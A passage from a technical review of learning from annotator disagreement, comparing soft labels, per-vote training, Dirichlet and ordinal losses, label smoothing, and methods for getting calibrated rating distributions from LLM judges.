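The two methods push a model in the same direction on average. As with hard labels, the slope for each score is the predicted probability minus the target. If the model predicts (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) for the parachute pair, the slopes are as follows.

| Target | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for entailment | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
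| One vote for neutral | 0.67 | −0.76 | 0.09 |
| Average over the five votes | 0.07 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| Soft label (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.07 | −0.16 | 0.09 |

The last two rows match because the slope is linear in the target. Over repeated samples of annotators, the average of ĝ is g, so the average slope is f − g for any number of votes. Training on even one vote per item therefore moves the model towards the population distribution on average.

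The equality holds only if every item has the same weight. If one item has 20 votes and another has 2, training on separate votes gives the first item ten times the influence of the second, while soft labels give them equal influence. Dividing each vote's loss by the number of votes for its item removes the difference.

Individual steps still differ, because a single vote is a noisier target than a soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, calculate the extra noise for a vote y drawn at random from the soft label. If e is the hard label for that vote, the expected squared length of the slope is

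E Σ (f(c) − e(c))² = Σ (f(c) − ĝ(c))² + 1 − Σ ĝ(c)².

The extra part, 1 − Σ ĝ(c)², is the entropy term of the Brier score. It is zero when everyone agrees and 0.48 for the parachute pair, so most of the noise comes from items people disagree on. Neural networks don't respond linearly to a sequence of steps, so two sequences with the same average direction can lead to different models.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this by training an image classifier from scratch on four-fifths of CIFAR-10H and scoring it on the rest. One version used soft labels, another drew one random vote per image before each pass through the data, and a third rotated through each image's votes in a fixed order. With all the votes available, the average log score over ten runs was 0.510 for soft labels and 0.505 for random votes, which is no real difference. Training on majority labels gave 0.728. The table shows the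 results when the researchers simulated having fewer votes, with five runs each.

| Votes per image | Soft labels | Random votes | Votes in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Separate votes did better in every row, but with only five runs, none of the differences could have been statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. All three methods also scored worse with 50 votes than with 25, so chance affected these averages about as much as the choice of method did.

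The advantage may arise because noisy steps make it harder for a network to memorise chance features of a small sample. Consistent with this, separate votes helped somewhat more on images whose sampled votes were far from the full distribution, although the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16). Redrawing the votes on every pass also helped: when the researchers kept each random vote for 50 passes, the log score worsened from 0.503 to 0.669. When they gave each image another image's votes, the score was 2.297, about what a model gets by giving all ten categories equal probability.

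### Other targets and outputs

Label smoothing produces soft targets without any extra votes. It mixes the hard label with an even distribution, so the target for category c is

(1 − s) × (hard label for c) + s/C,

where s is the amount of smoothing. With three categories and s = 0.3, every item whose majority label is entailment gets the target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). This discourages extreme predictions, but the target is the same whether annotators were unanimous or nearly evenly split.

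In multi-task training, one network has two output layers, the first predicting the soft label and the second the majority label. Its loss is the sum of the two cross-entropies. If 80% of annotators call a remark offensive, the loss is −0.8 log f₁ − 0.2 log(1 − f₁) − log f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the two layers' predicted probabilities of "offensive". Only f₁ is used in evaluation. The majority task is easier, and training on it is meant to improve the layers that both outputs share.

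A network can also have one output per annotator. Each output learns only from that person's votes, while the layers beneath it learn from everyone's. Kurniawan and colleagues give an example in which three annotators' predicted probabilities of voting "yes" are 60%, 30% and 90%. Averaging them predicts a "yes" share of 60%, whereas counting each annotator's most likely vote predicts two out of three, or 67%. Counting can be very inaccurate for rare labels. On the Australian legal texts, the smaller model's most likely vote for several areas of law was always "no", so counting predicted a share of zero for every text.

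Having a separate output for each annotator is useful when different people judged different items, because the average of the outputs covers the whole pool of annotators, not just the few who saw the item. This method needs annotator identities, which ChaosNLI lacks.

Other methods change the votes' proportions. "Ambiguous labelling" counts each label once, however many votes it received, so a nine-to-one split becomes an even one. Another method trains only on the vote to which the model currently assigns the highest probability, which reinforces the model's existing predictions.

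### A comparison of 14 methods

Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 such methods on six datasets, covering hate speech, offensive language, misogyny in Arabic, inference, moral sentiment and the legal texts. They trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on each dataset, and also trained the much larger LLaMA 3 on the English datasets. Soft labels beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. Separate votes also beat majority labels in 68, though not exactly the same ones. At least one of these two simple methods was among the best in 70 of the 78.

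Most of the exceptions involve metrics that use the majority label as the right answer, which is what the baseline trains for. With LLaMA, soft labels failed to improve on either of these metrics for the hate speech, offensive language and legal datasets. Separate votes failed on five of the same six combinations. Two groups of exceptions are harder to explain this way:

- On the Arabic dataset, separate votes failed on five of the six metrics, and soft labels failed only on the two majority-label metrics. This dataset has only about 1,000 texts with three votes each, and results for all methods varied more there.
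- With LLaMA on hate speech, soft labels also failed on soft accuracy and Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compare whole distributions.

The 78 results come from applying six metrics to 13 pairs of dataset and model, so they are less independent than they look. None of the metrics is a strictly proper score. The two simple methods are still a sensible default, because the results are consistent across datasets.

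Training directly on the test metric rarely helped. Kurniawan and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence and soft micro F1 as losses, and the simple methods matched or beat the models trained this way in 23 of 26 cases, even when scored on the metric used as the loss. All three exceptions were on the moral sentiment dataset. On hate speech, the smaller model trained on soft micro F1 predicted a share of zero for every text. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute this to hate speech being rare in the data. For yes-or-no judgements, this loss is the total variation distance, which is lowest on average when the model predicts the median of the votes, and the median is zero when yes votes are rare.

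Training LLaMA on separate votes worked better than training it on soft labels, both on hate speech and on ChaosNLI. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from the freedom to fit one vote at a time, but did not test this. Giving soft labels the same number of training steps did not help, so longer training does not explain the difference. The drawback of separate votes is that they make the ChaosNLI training data 100 times larger. Drawing one vote per item on each pass, as in the CIFAR-10H experiments, avoids this, but nobody has yet compared it with training LLaMA on all the votes.

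### Uneven numbers of votes

Some datasets have a handful of votes on most items and thousands on a few. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 anecdotes from an internet forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The anecdotes have 626,714 votes in total, in five categories such as "author", "other" and "nobody". The median anecdote has eight votes, but some have thousands.

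Soft labels treat eight votes and 8,000 as equally reliable, while training on separate votes lets the anecdotes with the most votes dominate. Lourie and colleagues tried a compromise in which the model predicts a distribution over possible sets of vote shares instead of a single set. They replace the softmax with α(c) = exp(z(c)), which gives one positive number per category. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. If A is the sum of the α(c), the mean predicted share for category c is α(c)/A, the same as the ordinary softmax output. A larger A means that the model is more certain of those shares.

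For a yes-or-no question, α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50) both predict an even split. With (1, 1), every population share is equally likely, and ten votes have an 18% chance of being unanimous. With (50, 50), the population share is very likely to be close to half, and that chance falls to 0.3%.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed counts. For k votes, with n(c) in category c, that probability is

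P(n) = [k! Γ(A)/Γ(k + A)] Π Γ(n(c) + α(c)) / (n(c)! Γ(α(c))),

where Γ extends the factorial to all positive numbers, with Γ(m) = (m − 1)! for whole m. The formula printed in the *Scruples* paper has slips in the terms that contain only vote counts, but these terms don't affect training.

This loss limits the influence of items with many votes. Suppose 80% of votes are "yes" and the model starts at α = (1, 1). The pull on the "yes" score is 0.70 with ten votes and 0.78 with 1,000. If each vote were a separate example for an ordinary softmax that predicts 50%, the pull would rise from 3 to 300. The influence is limited because knowing one anecdote's g exactly still gives only one observation of g for anecdotes of that kind.

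The table shows the cross-entropy against the soft labels on anecdotes that the models had not trained on, after temperature scaling.

| Training method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1.081 | 1.043 |
| Soft labels | 1.053 | 1.027 |
| Separate votes, unweighted | 1.074 | 1.045 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.059 | 1.027 |

Training on each vote as a separate, unweighted example lost most or all of the advantage over majority labels. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to uneven weighting, since items with more votes count more. The Dirichlet output did about as well as soft labels. On a companion dataset with five votes per item, soft labels and separate votes have equivalent losses, yet BERT scored 0.594 with one and 0.598 with the other, so gaps of a few thousandths may be chance.

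The main reason to choose the Dirichlet output is that A could distinguish items that divide the public from items the model doesn't understand. These scores use only the predicted shares, so they don't show whether A is accurate.

*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) uses Dirichlet distributions as training targets instead, so that a target can also reflect how confident and reliable each annotator is. For a yes-or-no question, a "yes" vote from someone with a stated uncertainty of 0.2 becomes α = (9, 1), with a mean of 90%. If the researchers consider that annotator only 50% reliable, the target becomes α = (2.33, 1), with a mean of 70%. When every annotator is fully certain and fully reliable, the combined target is the ordinary soft label. The approach needs a trustworthy measure of reliability. Scores based on agreement would give too little weight to sincere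 dissenters, as they do in spam filters.

### Losses for ordinal ratings

Cross-entropy on soft labels ignores the order of the ratings. One remedy splits a scale from 1 to C into C − 1 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the rating is above j. If four annotators give 1, 2, 2 and 5 on a five-point scale, the shares above 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025), which concerns damage to the vocal folds, uses these shares as targets. In the notation used here, its loss for one item is

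−Σ [ĝ(>j) log f(>j) + (1 − ĝ(>j)) log(1 − f(>j))], with j running from 1 to C − 1,

where ĝ(>j) and f(>j) are the observed and predicted shares above j. Like the ranked probability score, this loss penalises distant misses more than near ones. It is strictly proper, because each term is a log score. If the model answers each question with a separate output, it may predict contradictory shares, such as 30% above 3 and 40% above 4. Computing all the shares from one softmax prevents this.

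Zhang and Çöltekin compared this kind of loss with several others in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (May 2026). They used three-point ratings of offensiveness (about four votes per text) and hate speech (about 11 votes), and five-point ratings of toxicity (usually five votes). All models had the same architecture on top of a fixed text encoder. They then computed the rank correlation between the variances of the predicted distributions and the observed variances.

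| Training loss | Offensiveness | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | 0.393 | 0.454 | 0.307 |
| The same plus squared error of the mean | 0.386 | 0.445 | 0.303 |
| Cumulative cross-entropy | 0.371 | 0.449 | 0.306 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.372 | 0.445 | 0.298 |
| Squared error of the variance, predicted directly | 0.389 | 0.424 | 0.308 |

The differences are small. Zhang and Çöltekin single out Kullback-Leibler divergence as the weakest loss because it ignores the order of ratings, but on toxicity it trails the other distributional losses by less than 0.01. Among the losses for whole distributions, earth mover's distance gave the highest correlations, but also the largest squared error in predicted variance on hate speech and toxicity. Zhang and Çöltekin score only the variance and some measures derived from the ratings, so their results can't show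 which loss predicts the full distribution best.

All the models underestimated how sharply opposed some ratings were. Zhang and Çöltekin measure opposition as 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid), where P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of low, middle and high ratings. This measure reaches 1 when half the annotators choose the low end and half the high end. For texts with observed values near 1, the predicted values were about 0.4.

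Part of this gap would appear even for a perfect model. If 70% of a population gives the lowest rating and 30% the highest, the true index is 0.6. Four votes from that population split evenly 26% of the time, which gives an observed index of 1. Selecting texts for high observed opposition therefore picks many whose true opposition is lower. Zhang and Çöltekin mention noisy votes as one cause, along with the rarity of such texts in training and differences between annotators that are not apparent from the text.

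### Similarity ratings

Benito-Santos and Ghajari (2025), in *Beyond Averages*, trained models on Soft-STS-15, a set of 7,890 sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 5. They used the ordinal log-loss, which for a vote y is

−Σ d(y, i)^1.5 log(1 − f(i)),

where the sum runs over the ratings i and d(y, i) is the distance between y and i. Probability on a distant rating costs more than probability on a near one, and probability on the vote itself costs nothing.

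With more than two categories, this loss isn't proper. Suppose a scale has three equally spaced ratings, and half of a population chooses the lowest and half the highest. The prediction with the lowest expected loss puts 48% on the middle rating, which nobody chose, and 26% on each end. The loss therefore rewards putting too much probability on middle ratings when people are split between the extremes, no matter how many votes there are.

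In the experiment, the model trained with the ordinal log-loss did slightly worse than a simpler alternative that predicts only the mean rating and spreads probability around it in a bell curve. Their average earth mover's distances from the votes, with unequal steps between ratings, were 0.0342 and 0.0311 respectively. Temperature scaling reduced the ordinal log-loss model's distance to 0.0296, the best result in the study.

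Neither of the two better figures is achievable on new data. Benito-Santos and Ghajari chose a separate bell-curve width, and a separate temperature, for each combination of an item's most common rating and its level of disagreement. At test time they took both the rating and the level of disagreement from the test item's own votes. They acknowledge that the level of disagreement would be unknown in practice, and suggest predicting it or using one temperature for all items, but they report results for neither. The unadjusted model received no such information, so the comparison with it is also unequal. A single bell curve also does not describe people's ratings adequately, according to *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, which introduces about 15,000 Chinese sentence pairs with 150,000 ratings.

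### Soft labels against label smoothing

Soft labels might help only because they make a model less certain, in which case label smoothing would provide the same benefit without the need to collect multiple ratings per item. Kohli tested this on the inference pairs in ChaosNLI, using 2,179 for training, 467 for validation and 467 for testing. The model was DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, already trained on inference with ordinary labels. The table shows averages over five runs.

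| Training target | Accuracy | Squared distance | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.769 | 0.118 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, s = 0.05 | 0.765 | 0.109 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, s = 0.1 | 0.762 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, s = 0.2 | 0.764 | 0.098 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, s = 0.3 | 0.774 | 0.095 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, s = 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
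| Soft labels | 0.778 | 0.079 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing achieved a little over half of the reduction in Kullback-Leibler divergence that soft labels did, so reduced certainty explains part of the benefit. It did not improve the entropy correlation, which stayed between 0.446 and 0.489, compared with 0.643 for soft labels. Smoothed targets contain no information about which pairs people disagree about. Temperature scaling didn't close the gap with soft labels either.

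Kohli then divided the test pairs into thirds by the entropy of their votes and calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence in each.

| Training target | Lowest entropy | Middle | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, s = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, s = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft labels | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

The model trained with heavy smoothing did better than the one trained on soft labels on the most divided third of items, where an almost even distribution is a good guess. On the clearest third, its divergence was more than twice that of the soft-label model. Someone who tested only divisive items could conclude that annotators' votes are unnecessary.

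Soft labels kept their advantage over smoothing in several checks. With RoBERTa, a larger model, entropy correlation was 0.615 for soft labels and at most 0.366 for smoothing. With a version of DeBERTa not previously trained on inference, the gap between soft labels and the best smoothing grew from 0.154 to 0.175. In Kohli's test on 20 held-out annotators, the correlations were 0.577 for soft labels and 0.417 for the best smoothing.

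### How many votes to train on

The table gives Kohli's full results for training on fewer votes per pair. The percentages show how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100-vote soft labels each sample size achieved.

| Votes per pair | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Improvement | Entropy correlation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
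| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Divergence levels off near ten votes, while entropy correlation levels off between 20 and 50. According to Kohli, this is because divergence depends mostly on the share of the most common label, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. Entropy calculated from three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with entropy calculated from all 100, compared with 0.85 for 20 votes.

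The same pattern appeared with RoBERTa and on a set of 990 chatbot conversations rated for safety. On the conversations, three votes gave 90% of the improvement in divergence but 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The exact number of votes needed is less certain. With DeBERTa, two of the five runs needed 20 votes to pass 90% of the improvement in divergence, and three of the five needed 50 votes to pass 90% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

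These results don't show how to spend a budget, because the number of training pairs never changed. Three votes per pair is 6,537 votes in total, while 100 per pair is 217,900. Because the slope is right on average for any number of votes, collecting three votes on many more pairs might work as well as collecting 20 on these. Kohli leaves this open. The experiments also used all 100 votes on each validation pair to decide when to stop training. That is 46,700 votes, about seven times as many as in the three-vote training set, so a project with only three votes per pair would probably get worse results.

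Smoothing the counts can partly make up for having few votes. In a single-seed test with ten votes, adding a third of an imaginary vote to each category reduced the divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 reached with 100 votes. Smoothing biases the shares, as it does in evaluation, but a small bias in training can be worth accepting if it keeps the model from learning that a label is impossible just because none of ten people chose it. With three votes, adding a whole imaginary vote to each category was too much and raised the divergence from 0.160 to 0.209.

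### Gains in accuracy

Soft labels improve predicted distributions more reliably than they improve accuracy. Singh and colleagues compared them with majority labels on three datasets, training only a small network on top of fixed pretrained encoders. One dataset, POPQUORN, contains texts rated for politeness, with an average of 6.7 votes each. Another consists of 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H, chosen to cover a wide range of disagreement.

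| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H subset | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Accuracy rose only on ChaosNLI, but divergence fell on all three datasets, by 13%, 16% and 32%. The paper reports 32% as the average reduction, but the average of these figures is 20%, and only the image dataset reached 32%. Entropy correlation also rose on all three datasets, for example from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI. Kohli's model reached a higher correlation, 0.487, with majority labels alone. This suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of training target, although the two studies used different test pairs.

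In Kohli's main comparison, soft labels improved accuracy over majority labels by less than one percentage point, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across nine combinations of random seed and data split, soft labels beat the best label smoothing every time on divergence, squared distance and entropy correlation, but only twice on accuracy. With RoBERTa, though, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.4%. Small gains are unsurprising because accuracy depends only on which label is given the highest probability, and a majority label already contains that information.

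Some reported gains may also come from better majority labels. Collecting new votes can change an item's most common label, so a model trained on soft labels may be more accurate simply because its data contain fewer mistakes. Singh and colleagues and Kohli avoid this problem by deriving both the soft labels and the majority labels from the same votes. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to label images of digits, about six people per image. The most common label differed from the original one for about 3% of handwritten digits and 33% of artificial images that blend two digits.

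Pavlovic and colleagues trained networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, scoring against the new majority labels instead of the original ones raised accuracy by about three percentage points, whichever labels the network had trained on. Training on soft labels also gave somewhat higher accuracy than training on the new majority labels. On digits that everyone agreed about, for example, one network's accuracy was 95.2% with soft labels and 93.5% with majority labels. But Pavlovic and colleagues found that soft labels helped more in matching the predicted probabilities to people's answers on difficult images.

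## Obtaining rating distributions from large language models

A large language model can rate items without being trained on human votes for the task. Researchers increasingly use these models as "LLM judges" to rate summaries, comments or other models' answers in place of people. A judge normally outputs a single rating, so getting a distribution requires a separate method.

### Three ways to read a distribution

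Suppose researchers show a language model a remark and ask whether it is offensive, with A for yes and B for no. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" where the answer belongs and rescale them to add up to 1. These token probabilities measure how likely the model is to give each answer. When an answer has several tokens, researchers multiply their probabilities, so the probability of a −3 rating is the probability of a minus sign times the probability of a 3 after it. Companies that host models don't always reveal these probabilities.

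Repeated sampling doesn't require access to token probabilities. Researchers ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If the model answers immediately, the proportions approach the token probabilities with more runs. If it reasons first, the proportions also reflect differences in reasoning between runs, which can lead to different answers. A version that needs fewer runs asks for 30 answers in one output, as a string of letters beginning, for example, ABBBA, but each letter can depend on the ones before it.

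The model can also state percentages, such as "60% A, 40% B". When asked how a group of people would answer, it gives a forecast of g. When asked only how probable each answer is, it may instead give its confidence in its own judgement.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) began by comparing the methods on a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities for H and T were far from the given probability. Its answers were much closer when it wrote a 30-letter sequence or stated percentages.

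They then asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country had answered surveys, and how likely people were to read particular books. The table gives the average total variation distance between the predicted and real answers for two models of that time.

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 | 0.469 |
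| 30 answers in one output | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |

Giving every answer the same probability, which requires no information about the group, scored 0.363, better than the raw token probabilities. Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a distribution better than they can simulate it. Part of that gap is sampling noise, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would have an average distance of 0.115 from it.

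### The effect of instruction tuning

A language model's initial training minimises the log score for each next token in a large collection of text, which tends to move its probabilities towards the frequencies of different answers in that text. Developers then train it to follow instructions. If each question has only one example answer, that answer acts as a hard label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the outputs, and the language model learns to produce outputs with high scores.

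If answer c has reward r(c), the expected reward is Σ f(c) r(c). This is highest when all the probability is on the best answer, even if the next best is almost as good. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original distribution f₀. With a penalty of strength β on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from f₀, the best distribution is proportional to

f₀(c) exp(r(c)/β).

If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.8 and β = 0.1, an original 60/40 split between them becomes 92/8. Repeated sampling produces the same narrowed distribution because it draws from these probabilities. Asking the model to state percentages can avoid the problem, since it can put almost all its probability on writing "60%".

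In November 2026, Wang and Li tested more recent models in *Beyond Hard Labels*. They asked each model for the probability of each category and compared the result with the human votes. For the hard-label version, they put all the probability on the category the model considered most probable. One dataset has news sentences, each of which five people judged as factual, opinionated or mixed. The other has online comments, each of which at least two people judged for hate speech. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions and the votes.

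| Model | News, probabilities | News, hard label | Comments, probabilities | Comments, hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The stated probabilities were closer to the human distributions than hard labels were in all six comparisons, but a hard label is a weak baseline for items that divide people. Better evidence comes from news sentences to which a model gave the same top label. When that label was "factual" or "opinion", the share of annotators who agreed with it generally rose with the stated probability. There was no such trend for "mixed". The prompts didn't ask the models to predict how annotators would vote, so these results may understate how well the models can do it.

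### The value of 32 judges

Another option is to ask many different models and use their vote shares as f. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) measures what such a panel adds. Each of 32 models gave one label per item on 1,000 items from each of three ChaosNLI tasks. The models ran at temperature 0, so each gave its most probable answer.

With an item's 100 votes standing in for the population, the noise floor of m votes under squared distance is (1 − Σ ĝ(c)²)/m. The panel's value in human votes is the m at which this floor, averaged over the items, equals the panel's own distance:

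average of (1 − Σ ĝ(c)²) / average of Σ (f(c) − ĝ(c))².

| | MNLI | SNLI | Choosing the likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's squared distance from the votes | 0.197 | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Value in human votes | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Estimated limit with ever more similar judges | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Under the paper's formula for smaller panels, an average single judge is worth 1.0 to 1.3 votes, so the other 31 judges together add only about 1.3 to 2.5 votes. The judges tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging left 34% to 44% of the variation in their errors, compared with the roughly 3% that would have remained if the errors had been uncorrelated. On a further 1,000 comments rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 judges was worth 1.5 votes.

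Li and colleagues also use the variety in the judges' errors to calculate a higher figure, between 4.2 and 6.5 votes on the ChaosNLI tasks. Varied errors don't guarantee an accurate average, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for predicting g. Correcting for noise in the 100 human votes would raise the values by only 3% to 5%.

Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models whose errors overlapped less. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. On all four datasets, the new panels had a more accurate majority vote and matched the human distribution more closely, although Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items.

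The panel used only hard labels, so the study doesn't show what averaging the judges' stated probabilities would achieve. Training on votes from the task itself may help more than adding judges. Kohli's small DeBERTa model, trained on soft labels, had a squared distance of 0.079 on a mixture of MNLI and SNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, while the two panels averaged 0.144.

### Calibrating the output

Researchers can use some human votes to learn a correction to a judge's output without changing the judge. The simplest such correction is temperature scaling. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to vote shares, using nine combinations of model and data from CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI. The majority-label temperature had a worse Brier score in all nine, by 0.002 to 0.134.

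One temperature can flatten a distribution but can't move probability towards a particular rating. Dirichlet calibration can. It takes the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, multiplies them by a matrix W, adds a constant b(c) for each category, and applies a softmax:

f′ = softmax(W log f + b).

Temperature scaling is the special case in which W has 1/T on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is zero. Suppose a judge gives ratings of 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, while people usually divide between 3 and 4. A temperature of 3 changes the probabilities to 0.22, 0.57 and 0.22. Keeping that temperature and setting the entry of b for a rating of 4 to 1 gives 0.16, 0.41 and 0.43.

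Isotonic regression instead fits a separate rising curve for each category that maps the model's probability to the human share. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on 2,000 texts labelled for emotion, this brought GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen models closer to the human distributions than temperature scaling or subtracting each category's average error did. After calibration, the best of them still matched the human distributions much less closely than a model fine-tuned on the task did.

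Some calibration methods instead correct the distribution of scores over a dataset. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, match the quantiles of a judge's scores to those of human ratings, so that the judge's 80th percentile becomes the human 80th percentile. Each item can still have only one score, which gives no information about how people's ratings of it differ.

All these corrections need enough human ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds that rescaling a judge's scores is unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items, and that putting the same items in the prompt as examples works better. Even with plenty of data, calibration can't produce different predictions for two remarks if the judge gives them the same probabilities.

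### Fine-tuning on rating distributions

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model can learn to distinguish such remarks. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to make their token probabilities match vote shares. The loss gives a weight of 0.8 to the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the votes to the prediction and 0.2 to the cross-entropy with the majority label. Before each update, they also moved the vote shares, within a fixed distance, in the direction that increases the loss. This was meant to stop the model from fitting noise in a small sample of votes.

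The majority-label term pulls predictions away from g. For a yes-or-no item that splits 70/30, the loss without the adversarial step is lowest at a prediction of 76%, even with unlimited votes. The adversarial step happens to offset most of this shift. At the largest distance tested, the full loss is lowest at about 71%.

The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergences for Qwen. SummEval has ratings of news summaries, and MT-Bench has preferences between two chatbots' answers.

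| Training | SNLI | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08 | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
| Majority labels | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Rating distributions | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Accuracy was nearly the same after both kinds of training. The figures for the untrained model should be read cautiously, because Chen and colleagues used only the five most probable tokens, and the divergence depends heavily on the value given to a missing category. Removing the adversarial step raised the divergence only from 0.23 to 0.25 on MNLI, but from 0.52 to 0.64 on SummEval. The paper describes no validation set, so Chen and colleagues may have chosen the settings partly from results on the test items.

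### Changing a frozen model's hidden state

Between calibration and fine-tuning lies a method that leaves the weights alone but changes the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes a prompt, it passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from layer to layer. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, an October 2026 paper, add a learned correction to this state at one layer:

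h′ = h + αVa(x).

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the prompt. V contains a few directions, usually eight, in which the state can move, and a(x) sets how far it moves along each one for item x. A small linear function computes a(x) from the hidden state and the judge's original scores for the ratings. The number α scales the whole correction. The remaining layers process h′ as usual and produce new rating probabilities.

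To train the correction on ordinal ratings, Lyu and colleagues compute the ranked probability score for each annotator's vote and average the scores for each item. They then adjust V and the linear function to lower this average, keeping the language model's weights frozen. For nominal judgements, they use cross-entropy with slightly smoothed vote shares. They can then apply the trained correction to new items without collecting votes.

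They first checked whether changing one layer could work. When they calculated corrections from each test item's own votes, the average Jensen-Shannon distance for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.565 to 0.179. Restricting the corrections to eight shared directions gave 0.241. This shows only that suitable corrections exist, which is not very surprising because thousands of numbers in the hidden state control three to six rating probabilities.

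The real test used 14 benchmarks from eight groups of datasets. Eleven are ordinal, including ratings of summaries, conversations and chatbot answers. The three nominal ones are ChaosNLI, a sentiment dataset and the anecdotes from *Scruples*. The table shows Qwen's averages over the 14 benchmarks. The last column shows the average of the ranked probability score on ordinal benchmarks and the Brier score on nominal ones, both computed against individual votes.

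| Method | Jensen-Shannon distance | Proper score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 | 0.989 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.692 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.495 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 | 0.466 |

Steering had a lower distance than every calibration method on 13 of the 14 benchmarks and a better proper score on 12. With three other judges, its average distance was 0.017 to 0.020 below that of the best calibrator for each benchmark. However, Dirichlet calibration, which needs only the judge's output, gave most of the total improvement.

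Most of the ordinal benchmarks have about three votes per item, so much of the remaining distance may be noise. With three votes, a perfect prediction has an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.21 on an evenly split yes-or-no item and 0.48 on an item whose ratings are spread evenly over five points. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per test item, so it gives a clearer comparison. The distance there was 0.371 without correction, 0.214 with Dirichlet calibration and 0.198 with steering.

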